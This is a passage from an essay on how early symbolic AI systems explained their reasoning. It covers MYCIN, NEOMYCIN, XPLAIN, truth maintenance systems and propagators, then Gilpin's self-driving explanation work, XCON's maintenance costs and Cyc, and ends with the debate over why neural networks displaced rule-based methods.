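|---|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to doctors | +1.42 | 1 |
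| Be available at any time and place | +1.14 | 2 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | +0.99 | 3 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 13 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 14 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 15 |

The survey doesn't establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The two statements about accuracy used the word "never", and doctors who know that their colleagues make mistakes might well consider perfection an unreasonable demand. No statement covered whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist. So the doctors valued explanations more than perfection, but they might have valued ordinary accuracy as much as explanations.

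The sample was also unusual, since 85 of the 146 doctors had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149 at Stanford and affiliated practices nearby, of whom 41 percent replied. What people say they want from a program may also differ from what would lead them to use it.

### Trying to teach students with MYCIN

A doctor using MYCIN already knows a lot of medicine and may need only a reminder of the relevant rule, while a student needs to learn why the rule is correct and when to think of it. For his doctoral dissertation, Clancey (1979) built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. GUIDON discussed cases with students and kept a model of what each one knew. Much of what students needed was missing from the rules, although Clancey had expected most of the teaching material to be there because MYCIN could already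 explain itself.

MYCIN's rules, such as the one against giving tetracycline to young children, came without justifications, and its explanations also left out its plan. During one consultation, it asked whether the patient had ever had surgery, lived in crowded conditions, drank heavily or had caught the infection in hospital. It then asked about two throat and ear infections, the removal of the spleen, and burns. The sequence had no medical logic for a student to find, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them.

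Other sequences did have a purpose, which the rules concealed. Rule 535 reads, in simplified form:

1. If the infection is meningitis,
2. and there is only circumstantial evidence,
3. and the meningitis is bacterial,
4. and the patient is over 17,
5. and the patient is an alcoholic,

then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

MYCIN worked through these premises from top to bottom, so their order determined what it investigated and asked next, even though the order makes no logical difference. The first and third premises made it go sensibly from the general to the specific, deciding whether the patient had meningitis, and then whether the meningitis was bacterial, before it looked for particular bacteria. The fourth premise prevented MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Only the fifth expresses the medical link that the rule is about.

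The WHY command listed all five premises in the same way, so a student could easily conclude that turning 18 makes this kind of meningitis more likely. The trace is faithful, since MYCIN did check the patient's age, but it doesn't show that the age check was there only to keep MYCIN from asking a silly question.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. He illustrated them with the rule that links corticosteroids to *E. coli* meningitis:

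| Kind of knowledge | What it explains | In the corticosteroid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Why the program considers something at this point | Early on, look for facts that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | How the concepts are related | Taking steroids is one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and *E. coli* is one of the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis |
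| Support | Why the rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

It is difficult to decide how much support, or justification, to give for a rule. Clancey explains in steps why doctors should avoid tetracycline: the drug binds to growing bone, this discolours the teeth, and discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body. A teacher could add how the binding happens, and then the chemistry behind that. Clancey suggests stopping when the explanation reaches something the student already accepts, and few students will ask why discoloured teeth are undesirable.

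An explanation of a rule can also be memorable but false. Low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis, and medical students used to learn that this is because bacteria eat glucose. Researchers later discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember a correct rule.

Clancey argued that writing the missing steps into the rules would make MYCIN worse at diagnosis. Doctors rarely reason through the steps of a disease and often can't confirm them. They may never find out, for example, how bacteria reached a patient's brain. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Clancey therefore proposed keeping the quick rules for solving problems and storing the justifications for them separately, for use in explanations.

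Support also helps when a rule should be broken. A doctor who knows that tetracycline discolours teeth may still give it to a child whose infection could be fatal. MYCIN could not weigh one harm against the other because its rule included neither. Clancey also recalls cases of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the organism to these patients. Someone who knows how the disease spreads can make sense of these cases, but a rule that checks only where the patient has travelled would miss them.

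Clancey and Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, and wrote its strategy as general rules. One of these rules was to pursue unusual causes if there are any. The rule mentions no disease, and a separate classification lists which causes of bacterial meningitis count as unusual. NEOMYCIN could therefore explain its plan as well as the rule it was using.

The work took many hours with the people who had written the original rules, because nobody had recorded the purpose of each premise. NEOMYCIN still did not include support. Clancey compared several other expert systems, including programs that interpreted chemical data and planned laboratory experiments, and found that none of them included it either.

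### Keeping the reasons behind a program

William Swartout, a computer scientist at MIT, encountered the same problem in a program for dosing digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one. The program, described in his *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (1977), could explain in English how it worked out a dose and how it had applied its methods to a particular patient, but not why those methods were medically sensible. The programmers had needed that knowledge to write the program, but left it out because the program could run without it.

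His solution, which Swartout (1983) presents in *XPLAIN*, was to have another program write the adviser and keep a record of its reasons. XPLAIN starts with two kinds of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about the subject, and the domain principles are general methods for achieving goals. Swartout's best-known example concerns calcium:

1. The domain model states that a high level of calcium in the blood makes the heart more likely to produce extra beats, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of its rhythm. It also states that digitalis has the same effect.
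2. A domain principle states that if a patient has a condition that increases a danger, and the drug increases that danger too, the adviser should reduce the dose.
3. Starting from the goal of giving digitalis safely, XPLAIN searches the domain model for conditions that fit the principle. It finds high calcium, and writes a step that checks the patient's calcium level and lowers the dose if it is too high.
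4. XPLAIN saves the path from the goal to the finished step.

If a doctor asks why the adviser needs the calcium level, it can trace its reasoning back and explain that calcium and digitalis increase the same danger. The principle also applies to low potassium, so XPLAIN can produce and justify a second step without anyone writing a separate explanation. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis adviser with this method and judged the new explanations better than the original's.

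XPLAIN could also have helped the loan applicant. Its domain model might include the fact that people who have been in a job for less than two years are more likely to lose it, and one of its principles might be that borrowers need a secure income. The first lender could then explain why its rule depends on how long she has been in her job. If the two-year limit came from an old manual, the lender would have had no fact to derive it from, and might have noticed the problem before refusing anyone.

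But XPLAIN's justifications are only as good as the facts people give it. If the claim about calcium were false, the program would use it to justify a bad rule. The method also suits digitalis better than some of MYCIN's subject matter, because doctors understood why calcium mattered. Where doctors know only that two things tend to occur together, the program has no known mechanism to derive the rule from.

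### Which explanation changes people's minds

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system could trace its reasoning, justify its rules and describe its strategy. These explanations made the auditors more willing to accept its conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. Ye and Johnson expect similar results in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check.

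This supports Clancey's view that MYCIN left out something people need. But the sample of 20 auditors was small, and the study tested the explanations' plausibility by measuring whether they changed the auditors' beliefs. A wrong answer can also come with a persuasive explanation.

The justification for a rule can mislead, because it can be true and persuasive even when the program has applied the rule to the wrong facts. If someone types a child's age as 6 instead of 16, MYCIN will rule out tetracycline, and the explanation about growing teeth will sound reasonable. The doctor would have to ask HOW the program got the patient's age to find the mistake.

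## Systems that record what each conclusion depends on

Suppose the doctor does find the mistyped age. The doctor must then withdraw every conclusion that relied on it and can keep the rest of the diagnosis, but sorting them by hand is slow. A truth maintenance system is a program that does this sorting. It runs alongside a reasoning program and records what each conclusion depends on. It can then list the grounds for a conclusion, withdraw the conclusion if those grounds fail, and identify the premises behind a contradiction.

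### Withdrawing what no longer follows

Jon Doyle developed such a system as a master's student at MIT, as McAllester recounts in *Truth Maintenance* (1990), and published the version that later researchers built on in 1979. In Doyle's design, which de Kleer (1986) summarises in *An Assumption-based TMS*, a justification is a stored inference step with two lists. The conclusion holds if the program currently accepts everything on the in-list and nothing on the out-list. The out-list allows a program to take something for granted until evidence turns up against it. The first lender's refusal might look like this:

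| Conclusion | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| She started her job 14 months ago | The application form gives that date | Her employer disputes the date |
| Her income is unproven | She started her job 14 months ago | |
| Her debt burden is high | Debt payments are 45 percent of income | |
| Refuse the loan | Her income is unproven; her debt burden is high | |

When the employer's letter arrives, the program accepts that her employer disputes the date. This statement is on the out-list for the start date, so the program drops the start date, then the unproven income and the refusal, which depended on it. The high debt burden stays because nothing on its lists has changed. If the letter turns out to be a forgery, the lender withdraws it, and the program restores the refusal without applying the rules again, because it still has the justifications.

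The system also has to reject conclusions that support only each other. "Her job is secure because her income is steady" and "her income is steady because her job is secure" satisfy each other's in-lists, but neither has any other support, so Doyle's system accepts neither.

Now suppose tax records show that the same employer was already paying her 20 months ago. The form and the tax records can't both be right, so the reasoning program reports a contradiction. The truth maintenance system traces the contradiction back through the justifications to the assumptions behind it. It keeps the information about her debts, which played no part in the contradiction, and rejects either the form or the tax records. The justifications don't show which of them is wrong, so it may reject the correct one.

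A truth maintenance system treats statements as symbols with no internal meaning, and only the reasoning program handles their content, such as dates and debts. The system therefore has no rule justification unless someone has put one in.

### Keeping every minimal set of assumptions

Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, ran into a different limitation of Doyle's system while working on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and predicts the voltages. If a prediction disagrees with a measurement, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. An engineer then wants to compare the possible faults and choose the measurement that best distinguishes them. But Doyle's system could hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time and had no direct way of returning to an earlier set.

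De Kleer's system gives each conclusion a label, which lists every minimal set of assumptions that supports it. DeCoste (1991) sets out four conditions that a label must meet. No listed set may contain a known contradiction, and the conclusion must follow from each set. Any other consistent set that supports the conclusion must contain one of the listed sets. No listed set may contain another.

One of de Kleer's examples has five assumptions, A to E. They could be that five measuring instruments are working. The program has established that *x* + *y* = 1 if A and B hold, or if B, C and D hold. It has also established that *x* = 1 if A and C hold, or if D and E hold. Earlier work has shown that A, B and E cannot all be true. The program now deduces that *y* = 0, and finds the label by combining each support for the first equation with each support for the second:

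| Support for *x* + *y* = 1 | Support for *x* = 1 | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, C | A, B, C | Keep |
| A, B | D, E | A, B, D, E | Drop, because it contains A, B, E |
| B, C, D | A, C | A, B, C, D | Drop, because A, B, C is enough |
| B, C, D | D, E | B, C, D, E | Keep |

If instrument A turns out to be broken, the program can still conclude that *y* = 0, because B, C, D and E together support it. If B is broken, both sets fail and the conclusion loses its support. The program can find both results by checking the label, without repeating any of the reasoning.

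The number of possible sets could become unmanageable. Each assumption can be in or out, so *n* assumptions allow 2ⁿ combinations, and twenty allow 1,048,576. De Kleer nevertheless considered the system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only the minimal sets and a contradiction among a few assumptions eliminates many combinations at once. With twenty assumptions, a conflict between A, B and E rules out 131,072 combinations. De Kleer argued that only a cleverly constructed problem would make the program consider every combination.

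But labels can become unmanageable long before that. Suppose a loan approval requires ten facts, and either of two documents is enough to prove each fact. There are only twenty assumptions, one for the reliability of each document, and no contradictions. The approval still has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets of assumptions, one for each way of choosing a document for every fact. With twenty facts, it has 1,048,576. The example is realistic, and DeCoste's work is about such label explosions. A list of the ten facts and the two documents for each would also be a better explanation for the applicant than a list of 1,024 sets.

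Deleting a faulty inference in de Kleer's system is harder than withdrawing an assumption, which is easy. If the inference produced a contradiction, the program will have removed sets of assumptions from labels throughout, and it has to restore them all. De Kleer therefore adds an assumption, such as "the two-year rule is correct", to any inference that might need withdrawing. Anyone who later rejects the rule can then drop that assumption. Each rule handled this way adds one assumption, which doubles the number of possible combinations.

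### Measuring a building with a barometer

Propagators, which Sussman recommended to Lemmer-Webber as a basis for accountable software, attach these records to the data itself. *The Art of the Propagator* (Radul and Sussman, 2009) describes a program as a network of cells and propagators. A cell holds the information gathered so far about one quantity, and this information may be partial, such as "between 44 and 49". A propagator is a small program that runs when certain cells change and adds what follows from their contents to other cells. Several propagators can add to the same cell, which combines their contributions and records their sources.

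Radul and Sussman use the old puzzle of finding the height of a building with a barometer. One method is to stand the barometer on the ground and measure shadows. The barometer is 0.30 to 0.32 metres tall and casts a shadow of 0.36 to 0.37 metres. The building's shadow is 54.9 to 55.1 metres long. The ratio of height to shadow is the same for both, so

height = building's shadow × barometer's height / barometer's shadow

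The smallest possible result is 54.9 × 0.30 / 0.37 = 44.514 metres and the largest is 55.1 × 0.32 / 0.36 = 48.978 metres. The cell for the building's height now holds this range, labelled "shadows".

Another method is to drop the barometer off the roof. It takes 2.9 to 3.1 seconds to land. An object that falls for *t* seconds drops *h* = ½*gt*² metres, where *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is between 9.789 and 9.832. That gives a height of 41.163 to 47.243 metres. If both measurements are sound, the height must lie where their ranges overlap, between 44.514 and 47.243 metres. The lower limit comes from the shadows and the upper limit from the fall, so the label lists both. A less precise timing of 2.9 to 3.3 seconds would have given 41.2 to 53.5 metres, which would not have narrowed the range from the shadows, so the label would still list only "shadows".

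Propagators can also use a formula in reverse. If the building is at least 44.514 metres tall, the fall took at least 3.0091 seconds, so the shadow measurement narrows the estimate of the fall time. The building's superintendent then tells the experimenters, in exchange for a barometer, that the height is exactly 45 metres. The fall time must be √(2 × 45 / *g*), which is between 3.0255 and 3.0322 seconds. The fall time was originally uncertain by 0.2 seconds; it is now uncertain by less than 0.007, and its label is "shadows, superintendent".

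However, "shadows" does not belong in that label. The calculation uses only the superintendent's figure and *g*, and Radul and Sussman get the same range elsewhere in the paper without measuring any shadows. Someone who relied on the label might measure the shadows again unnecessarily. Radul and Sussman acknowledge the problem, which arises because each cell in this version of the program combines contributions one at a time, so a source can stay in the label after better information has made it irrelevant.

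A more elaborate version, which borrows from truth maintenance, stores several values in a cell, each with its own sources. The user can then choose which sources to trust:

| Trusted sources | Height in metres | Sources in the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 44.514–48.978 | Shadows |
| Fall time | 41.163–47.243 | Fall time |
| Shadows, fall time | 44.514–47.243 | Shadows, fall time |
| Shadows, fall time, superintendent | 45 | Superintendent |

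Withdrawing the superintendent's word returns the height to 44.514–47.243 metres, and the fall time would widen again to 3.0091–3.1 seconds. If the user withdraws the shadows instead, the height stays at 45 metres and the fall time at 3.0255–3.0322 seconds, so neither depended on the shadows. Radul and Sussman removed a similar unneeded source, the fall time, from the label for the barometer's height. When they withdrew it, the answer didn't change, and the program kept the shorter label from then on.

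They next added an estimate from air pressure, which put the height between 46 and 50 metres. The program reported that the superintendent's figure and the pressure reading contradicted each other. It gave no height, but it could still use conclusions that didn't depend on both. Without the superintendent's figure, the height was 46 to 47.243 metres. Without the pressure reading, it was 45 metres. The program left the user to choose between the two sources.

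Knowing the source of a contradiction also speeds up a search. In another of their puzzles, five people live on five different floors, and clues such as "Fletcher does not live on the fifth floor" determine who lives where. Ignoring these constraints, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign the floors. If a guess fails because it puts Fletcher on the fifth floor, the program can rule out all 625 assignments that put him there. It found the answer after 63 dead ends, while a simple search would have examined 582 assignments.

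A label can name only the premises that a programmer thought to label. In the barometer example, the program treats *g* as a constant and gives it no label. If someone had typed 8.789 to 8.832 by mistake, the program would have calculated a height of 36.958 to 42.438 metres from the fall time and reported that the fall time contradicted the shadows, although both were right. Labels also don't show how the program used the premises, so "shadows, fall time" contains neither formula. Radul and Sussman note that a program can store each step as well, which is better for explanations but takes more memory.

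### The car can explain

Sussman and Lalana Kagal, also at MIT, led a project that applied propagators to vehicles. *The Car Can Explain!* describes a car that a person and a machine drive together. After an accident, the police, the insurers and anyone injured will want to know whether the person or the machine was responsible. The project first established what happened during a trip and then explained why.

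Leilani Gilpin, a doctoral student on the project, said in the talk *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving* that the researchers could not get data from real accidents. A car's components report their state over an internal network, but manufacturers use different codes and do not publish them, so Gilpin and a colleague, Ben Yuan, adapted a video game engine to simulate a car and its messages.

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes the resulting system. The simulator records the car's state every 0.005 seconds. A program looks for events such as braking or turning, and for times when they overlap. It then passes these intervals to two models built from propagators. One model covers the brakes, steering and engine, and represents only changes such as "increasing" and "decreasing". The other estimates the forces on each wheel.

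Gilpin simulated four skids on a motorway exit, in which the rear wheels lost their grip while the front wheels kept theirs. In the log of one skid, the car is travelling at 60.3 miles per hour. The driver brakes lightly, and the driver-assistance system brakes too. About three and a half seconds later, the driver brakes hard while steering, and within 0.04 seconds the wheel monitor detects a skid. The force model's explanation was that the rear wheels had lost traction, so the force pressing them onto the road must have decreased, and that this agreed with the accelerometers. For a normal stop, a user could ask the other model why the hydraulic pressure in the brakes was rising. The answer listed the two quantities the model had used and traced them back to a change in braking in the log.

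These examples show that the method can produce a readable account of a skid, but not how often the account would be right. Gilpin did not test the models on a real car. The models also ran separately, so their output couldn't show whether a car was slowing because of its brakes, a hill or both. The method produced explanations only after the event.

### Checking what the camera reports

Propagators need a model of the system they explain, and nobody has such a model for the neural networks that recognise objects in a self-driving car's camera images. Gilpin instead put a "reasonableness monitor" around such a network to check its output against everyday knowledge.

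Given the description "a mailbox crosses the street", the monitor identifies crossing as a kind of movement, which requires something that can move by itself. It looks up "mailbox" in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, finds that it is an object, and rejects the description. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the monitor accepts it, because a hurricane can move a mailbox. For driving decisions, the monitor uses rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook.

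Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 descriptions, half of them reasonable, and it misjudged 18. Fourteen of these errors came from ConceptNet and four from the sentence parser. The monitor correctly judged all 24 driving cases, which covered every combination of four traffic-light states, three manoeuvres, and a pedestrian being present or absent. Gilpin wrote the descriptions in both sets instead of using output from a camera network. A separate study measured the plausibility of the monitor's explanations by asking 100 people how convincing they were, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5.

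In one error, the monitor accepted "a hamburger crossing the street". Its explanation was that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. This followed logically from ConceptNet, which listed hamburgers as food and food as animals. The explanation is faithful, and its absurdity is useful because any reader can see which premise to correct.

Gilpin's full design puts a monitor around each part of the car and adds a synthesiser, a program that compares the monitors' explanations when the parts disagree. It builds a tree of arguments that people can question, including by asking what would have happened under different conditions. Gilpin's main test case was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's vision system kept changing its label for her, using "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle", among others. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light,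 had detected something moving in the same place, but the software that combined the reports ignored that detection. Gilpin reports that the synthesiser can accept that an object is there while discounting the inconsistent labels.

The Uber crash is a favourable case for this method because the vision system contradicted itself. If a network consistently reported a person as a plastic bag blowing across the road, the monitor would accept the report, because a plastic bag is a reasonable thing to see there. Gilpin acknowledges the same problem with computer-generated image captions, which often describe a sensible scene that isn't the one in the picture.

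### Where the record stops

A propagator network treats a neural network's report like the superintendent's word. The car's dependency record might show that it braked because the front camera reported a pedestrian ahead. An investigator could withdraw the camera's report and see whether the lidar alone would have made the car brake. But the record doesn't show why the neural network took those pixels for a pedestrian, whereas the experimenters could have asked the superintendent how she knew the height.

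Extending the record into the neural network would not help much. When a propagator adds two numbers, the label on the sum combines the labels on both. Each unit in a neural network adds up contributions from many others, so the labels would grow from layer to layer until "pedestrian" depended on practically every pixel, or about two million premises for an ordinary high-definition image. That record would have the same problem as the complete record of weights and activations discussed earlier.

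An engineer could instead look for something like de Kleer's minimal sets by dividing the image into 20 regions and finding which groups of regions are enough for the network to report a pedestrian. Finding every such group could take 1,048,576 runs. Finding one small group takes about 20 if the engineer blanks out the regions one by one and restores any whose removal changes the answer. The lender's staff tested the loan file the same way. This method treats the network as a black box, and the result may depend on what the engineer puts in the blank regions.

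Labels can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If the front and side cameras are listed as separate sources but the same neural network interprets both, they may agree only because the network made the same mistake twice. De Kleer's circuit programs suggest adding the premise "the recognition network works in this light" to everything the network outputs. If the lidar data conflicts with that output, the premise will then be listed among the possible causes.

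Despite these gaps, a dependency record would be valuable after a crash. It reduces "why did the car brake?" to "was there a pedestrian in front of it?", which people can often answer by looking at the stored image. The record is much less useful when nobody can check the premise independently, such as a network's prediction that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. And if the image shows that the network was wrong, an engineer still has to find out whether it will make the same mistake again.

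## What the symbolic techniques cost and why they were set aside

By 1980, expert systems could explain their conclusions, yet most AI systems built since then cannot. Explaining conclusions was one of the smaller parts of the work that symbolic systems required, but a common account is that explanation disappeared because rule-based systems as a whole took too much. Douglas Lenat, one of the symbolic approach's most committed defenders, partly accepted this account. He spent four decades on Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as logical rules. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, call it understandable that almost all AI researchers abandoned such work, given how laborious the reasoning is and how many rules it needs.

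### Getting knowledge out of experts

Researchers call turning specialists' knowledge into rules "knowledge acquisition". *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the Stanford group's book on MYCIN, describes it as the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. A programmer called a knowledge engineer worked out with a doctor which concepts the program needed and wrote rules in those terms. The engineer then ran the program on real cases and showed the doctor the results. Doctors could spot a bad rule much more easily in a particular case than in the abstract.

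The group tried to manage without the engineer, but had little success. Its editing tools were probably good enough for experts on very simple subjects, but the more complex the subject, the less time experts seemed to have. The group also considered having a program read medical journals, but rewriting the articles simply enough for the program would have taken as much thought as writing the rules. MYCIN and its relatives took six doctoral dissertations and at least as much work by other people.

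The amount of work required was also hard to predict. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers assemble a VAX computer from about 400 components, and a typical system had around 90. Specialists had to check each order for missing parts and work out where everything went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program called R1 to do this. In *The Formative Years*, he recalls spending three person-months on a first version with 250 rules, which could handle simple orders, and guessing that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

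DEC's experts could think of those special cases only when R1 got an order wrong. They swore, mistakenly, that they had told McDermott everything about two subtasks, so he wrote those parts as ordinary code instead of rules.

In late 1979, six experts spent about 58 hours checking R1's answers for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The program had taken less than a person-year of work, and DEC started using it in January 1980. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Wrong or missing rules caused about two-fifths of these reports, affecting roughly one order in six. The rest came from errors in the component data, order-entry mistakes and staff misunderstandings.

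### Twelve rules a day

DEC renamed the program XCON, and it kept growing:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff. DEC set up a group of 12 to maintain XCON, five of whom worked on the rules. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

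Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed well but was becoming harder to change.

One reason was that the rules affected each other. Neumann (1988) explains in *Configuration Expert Systems* that rules work best when the overall order of the steps doesn't need to be fixed, but XCON had to do its subtasks in sequence. Its programmers therefore added conditions such as "the current task is assigning a power supply", which switched groups of rules on and off. Over the years, they also used tricks to force rules into the right order. Some rules applied to several situations, so a programmer who wanted to change one could not be sure what it was originally for.

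Clancey had found the same problem in MYCIN, where one rule checked the patient's age only to avoid a silly question. XCON would probably have cost DEC less to maintain if its programmers had recorded the purpose of each rule.

Much of the work would have been necessary with any method because the products kept changing. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a later system for ordering telephone equipment from AT&T. It kept most of its product knowledge in one place, in a form that product experts could read, and checked new entries for contradictions. Some of AT&T's products still changed almost as fast as DEC's, which changed at a yearly rate of 40 to 50 percent. The updates were worth making because the system could send a valid order to the factory at the push of a button, while preparing one by hand had taken one to two weeks.

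XCON was also worth its cost. According to a University of Auckland text, it cost many millions of dollars, and DEC estimated that it saved around $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower figure of $25 million a year and adds that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. Even $25 million a year would have paid for a maintenance group several times the original size.

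### Sixty questions or one phone call

MYCIN did about as well as specialists in its evaluation, but the Stanford group never tested it on hospital wards as planned, and retired its knowledge base on infections in 1978. A consultation usually required 50 or 60 typed answers, and the number rose as the group added rules. Few doctors wanted to type anything, and they could phone a specialist instead. They also could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but the group decided that connecting MYCIN to them was not worth the expense for a research program.

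Hospitals also lacked suitable machines. The group had written MYCIN in a version of Lisp that ran on the large computers in computer science laboratories, and had little reason to rewrite it for smaller ones. Even with a suitable machine, a hospital would have got advice on only a few kinds of infection. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, the group could find funding only for the computer science. The doctors it worked with every day, at a teaching hospital, may not have needed help choosing antibiotics, and did not want it. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the group had at first naively expected the world to adopt any program that solved an important problem well.

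The only shortcoming of MYCIN's explanations was that they explained too little. The program's rules mixed medical knowledge with strategy, so a doctor could not quickly see why it reasoned as it did.

The group later tried an experimental version of ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment. The doctor entered a treatment plan, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. This saves the doctor a long consultation when the two plans agree.

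### Amniotic fluid from a man

Rule-based programs can also fail in situations their builders did not foresee. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, had come from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but apparently nothing that connected the fluid with pregnancy.

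In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) call this weakness brittleness. They name it and the labour required as major limitations in building large software. Cyc was supposed to overcome both by giving programs a store of common sense to fall back on.

Cyc's staff found much of this knowledge by looking at what writers leave out. Someone who reads that a groom led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" knows that the head belongs to the horse. The staff would therefore write that horses have heads and barns do not, and extend the first statement to animals in general. They would add that an animal normally has one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another animal.

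One general rule can replace many specific ones. Cyc uses one rule about the biological classification of species to distinguish a moose from a mouse. Writing a separate rule for each pair of 10,000 kinds of living things would have taken about 100 million rules.

Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc took four decades of work, 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Liu's *Cyc* puts the number of rules at 30 million and the cost at $200 million. Each rule cost only about $7, but Cyc needed so many that the total was enormous. Spending faster would not have helped much, because total output generally fell when the company behind Cyc tried larger teams. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reported that the company, which then had 54 employees, sold services mainly to pay for the knowledge base.

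Liu concludes that Cyc shows no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat and Marcus point out that it can almost instantly answer questions nobody prepared it for, such as how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had. Both claims can be true, because a program can reach trillions of correct conclusions that hardly anyone needs.

### How Cyc bought speed

Computing the conclusions also took time. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that programs reasoning from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems because each step achieved little. Other expert systems mostly relied on specialists' ready-made tactics.

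XCON did so too, and its processing time was manageable. During 1980, the time for an average order rose from 2.5 minutes to 15, partly because orders became more complex but mostly because DEC moved the program to a different machine. DEC wanted it under two minutes, and McDermott expected a faster version of the software that ran the rules to bring it down to about 1.5.

Cyc had a harder problem because it needed a logic that could express what one person wants another to believe about a third, and no known general method reasons quickly in such a logic. Lenat's team therefore added special-purpose reasoners, each of which is fast at one type of problem. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general method might have to follow dozens of links, from the city to the state and onwards. One of Cyc's reasoners works out these chains in advance and looks up the answer. Others apply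 the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

The Cyc team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that the system sometimes ran a little faster.

When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its step-by-step reasoning to human experts and asked how they themselves avoided so many steps. The answers often led to a new reasoner. The team therefore made Cyc faster by acquiring yet more knowledge, which was easier because the readable reasoning gave the experts something specific to criticise.

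### Cats and can openers

A rival account holds that hand-written rules could never have covered perception and ordinary language, however much sponsors spent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that people cannot explain how they do most of the things they do. People can recognise a cat, for example, without being able to give a knowledge engineer a rule that works on every photograph.

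Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but general methods that exploit growing computer power later overtake those programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

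The chess example is less damaging to symbolic AI than the others. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, searched huge numbers of positions and judged them partly by criteria people had written. Faster computers can therefore help symbolic programs too, if people can describe the problem in symbols.

A concession from the symbolic side supports Hinton on perception. Lenat and Marcus say that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. If so, a logic designed to match the expressive range of English is unlikely to express these things either.

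The evidence on language is more mixed. MYCIN could interpret short replies by matching keywords, because it had asked the question and the type of answer was predictable. When the group gave a program free-text descriptions of patients, the facts it extracted were mostly correct, but it missed many others. The group could not find general patterns that covered the variety of verbs doctors used. The first lender in the loan example has the same limitation, since its three rules work only after someone has extracted the applicant's income, debts and start date from her file.

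Cyc comes closest to testing whether enough money could have solved the language problem. After 2,000 person-years of work, Lenat and Marcus still regarded understanding ordinary language as one of AI's hardest problems. But Cyc was one project, and Liu criticises its secrecy and insularity, so a better-run project might have got further. The rival account is therefore strongest for perception and probably right about language, but it doesn't apply to computer orders, where XCON's rules worked.

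### What the tests rewarded

Defenders of symbolic AI can reply that researchers and investors followed benchmarks, and that the benchmarks did not score explanations. In 2012, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won ImageNet, a competition to name the objects in photographs. The correct name was missing from its five guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A program that could also explain why a picture showed a leopard would not have scored any higher.

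This is true of the scoring, but the runner-up was not a rule-based system either. It also learned from examples, using image measurements that people had designed. A set of hand-written rules that could not find the leopard would still have lost if the contest had awarded points for explanation.

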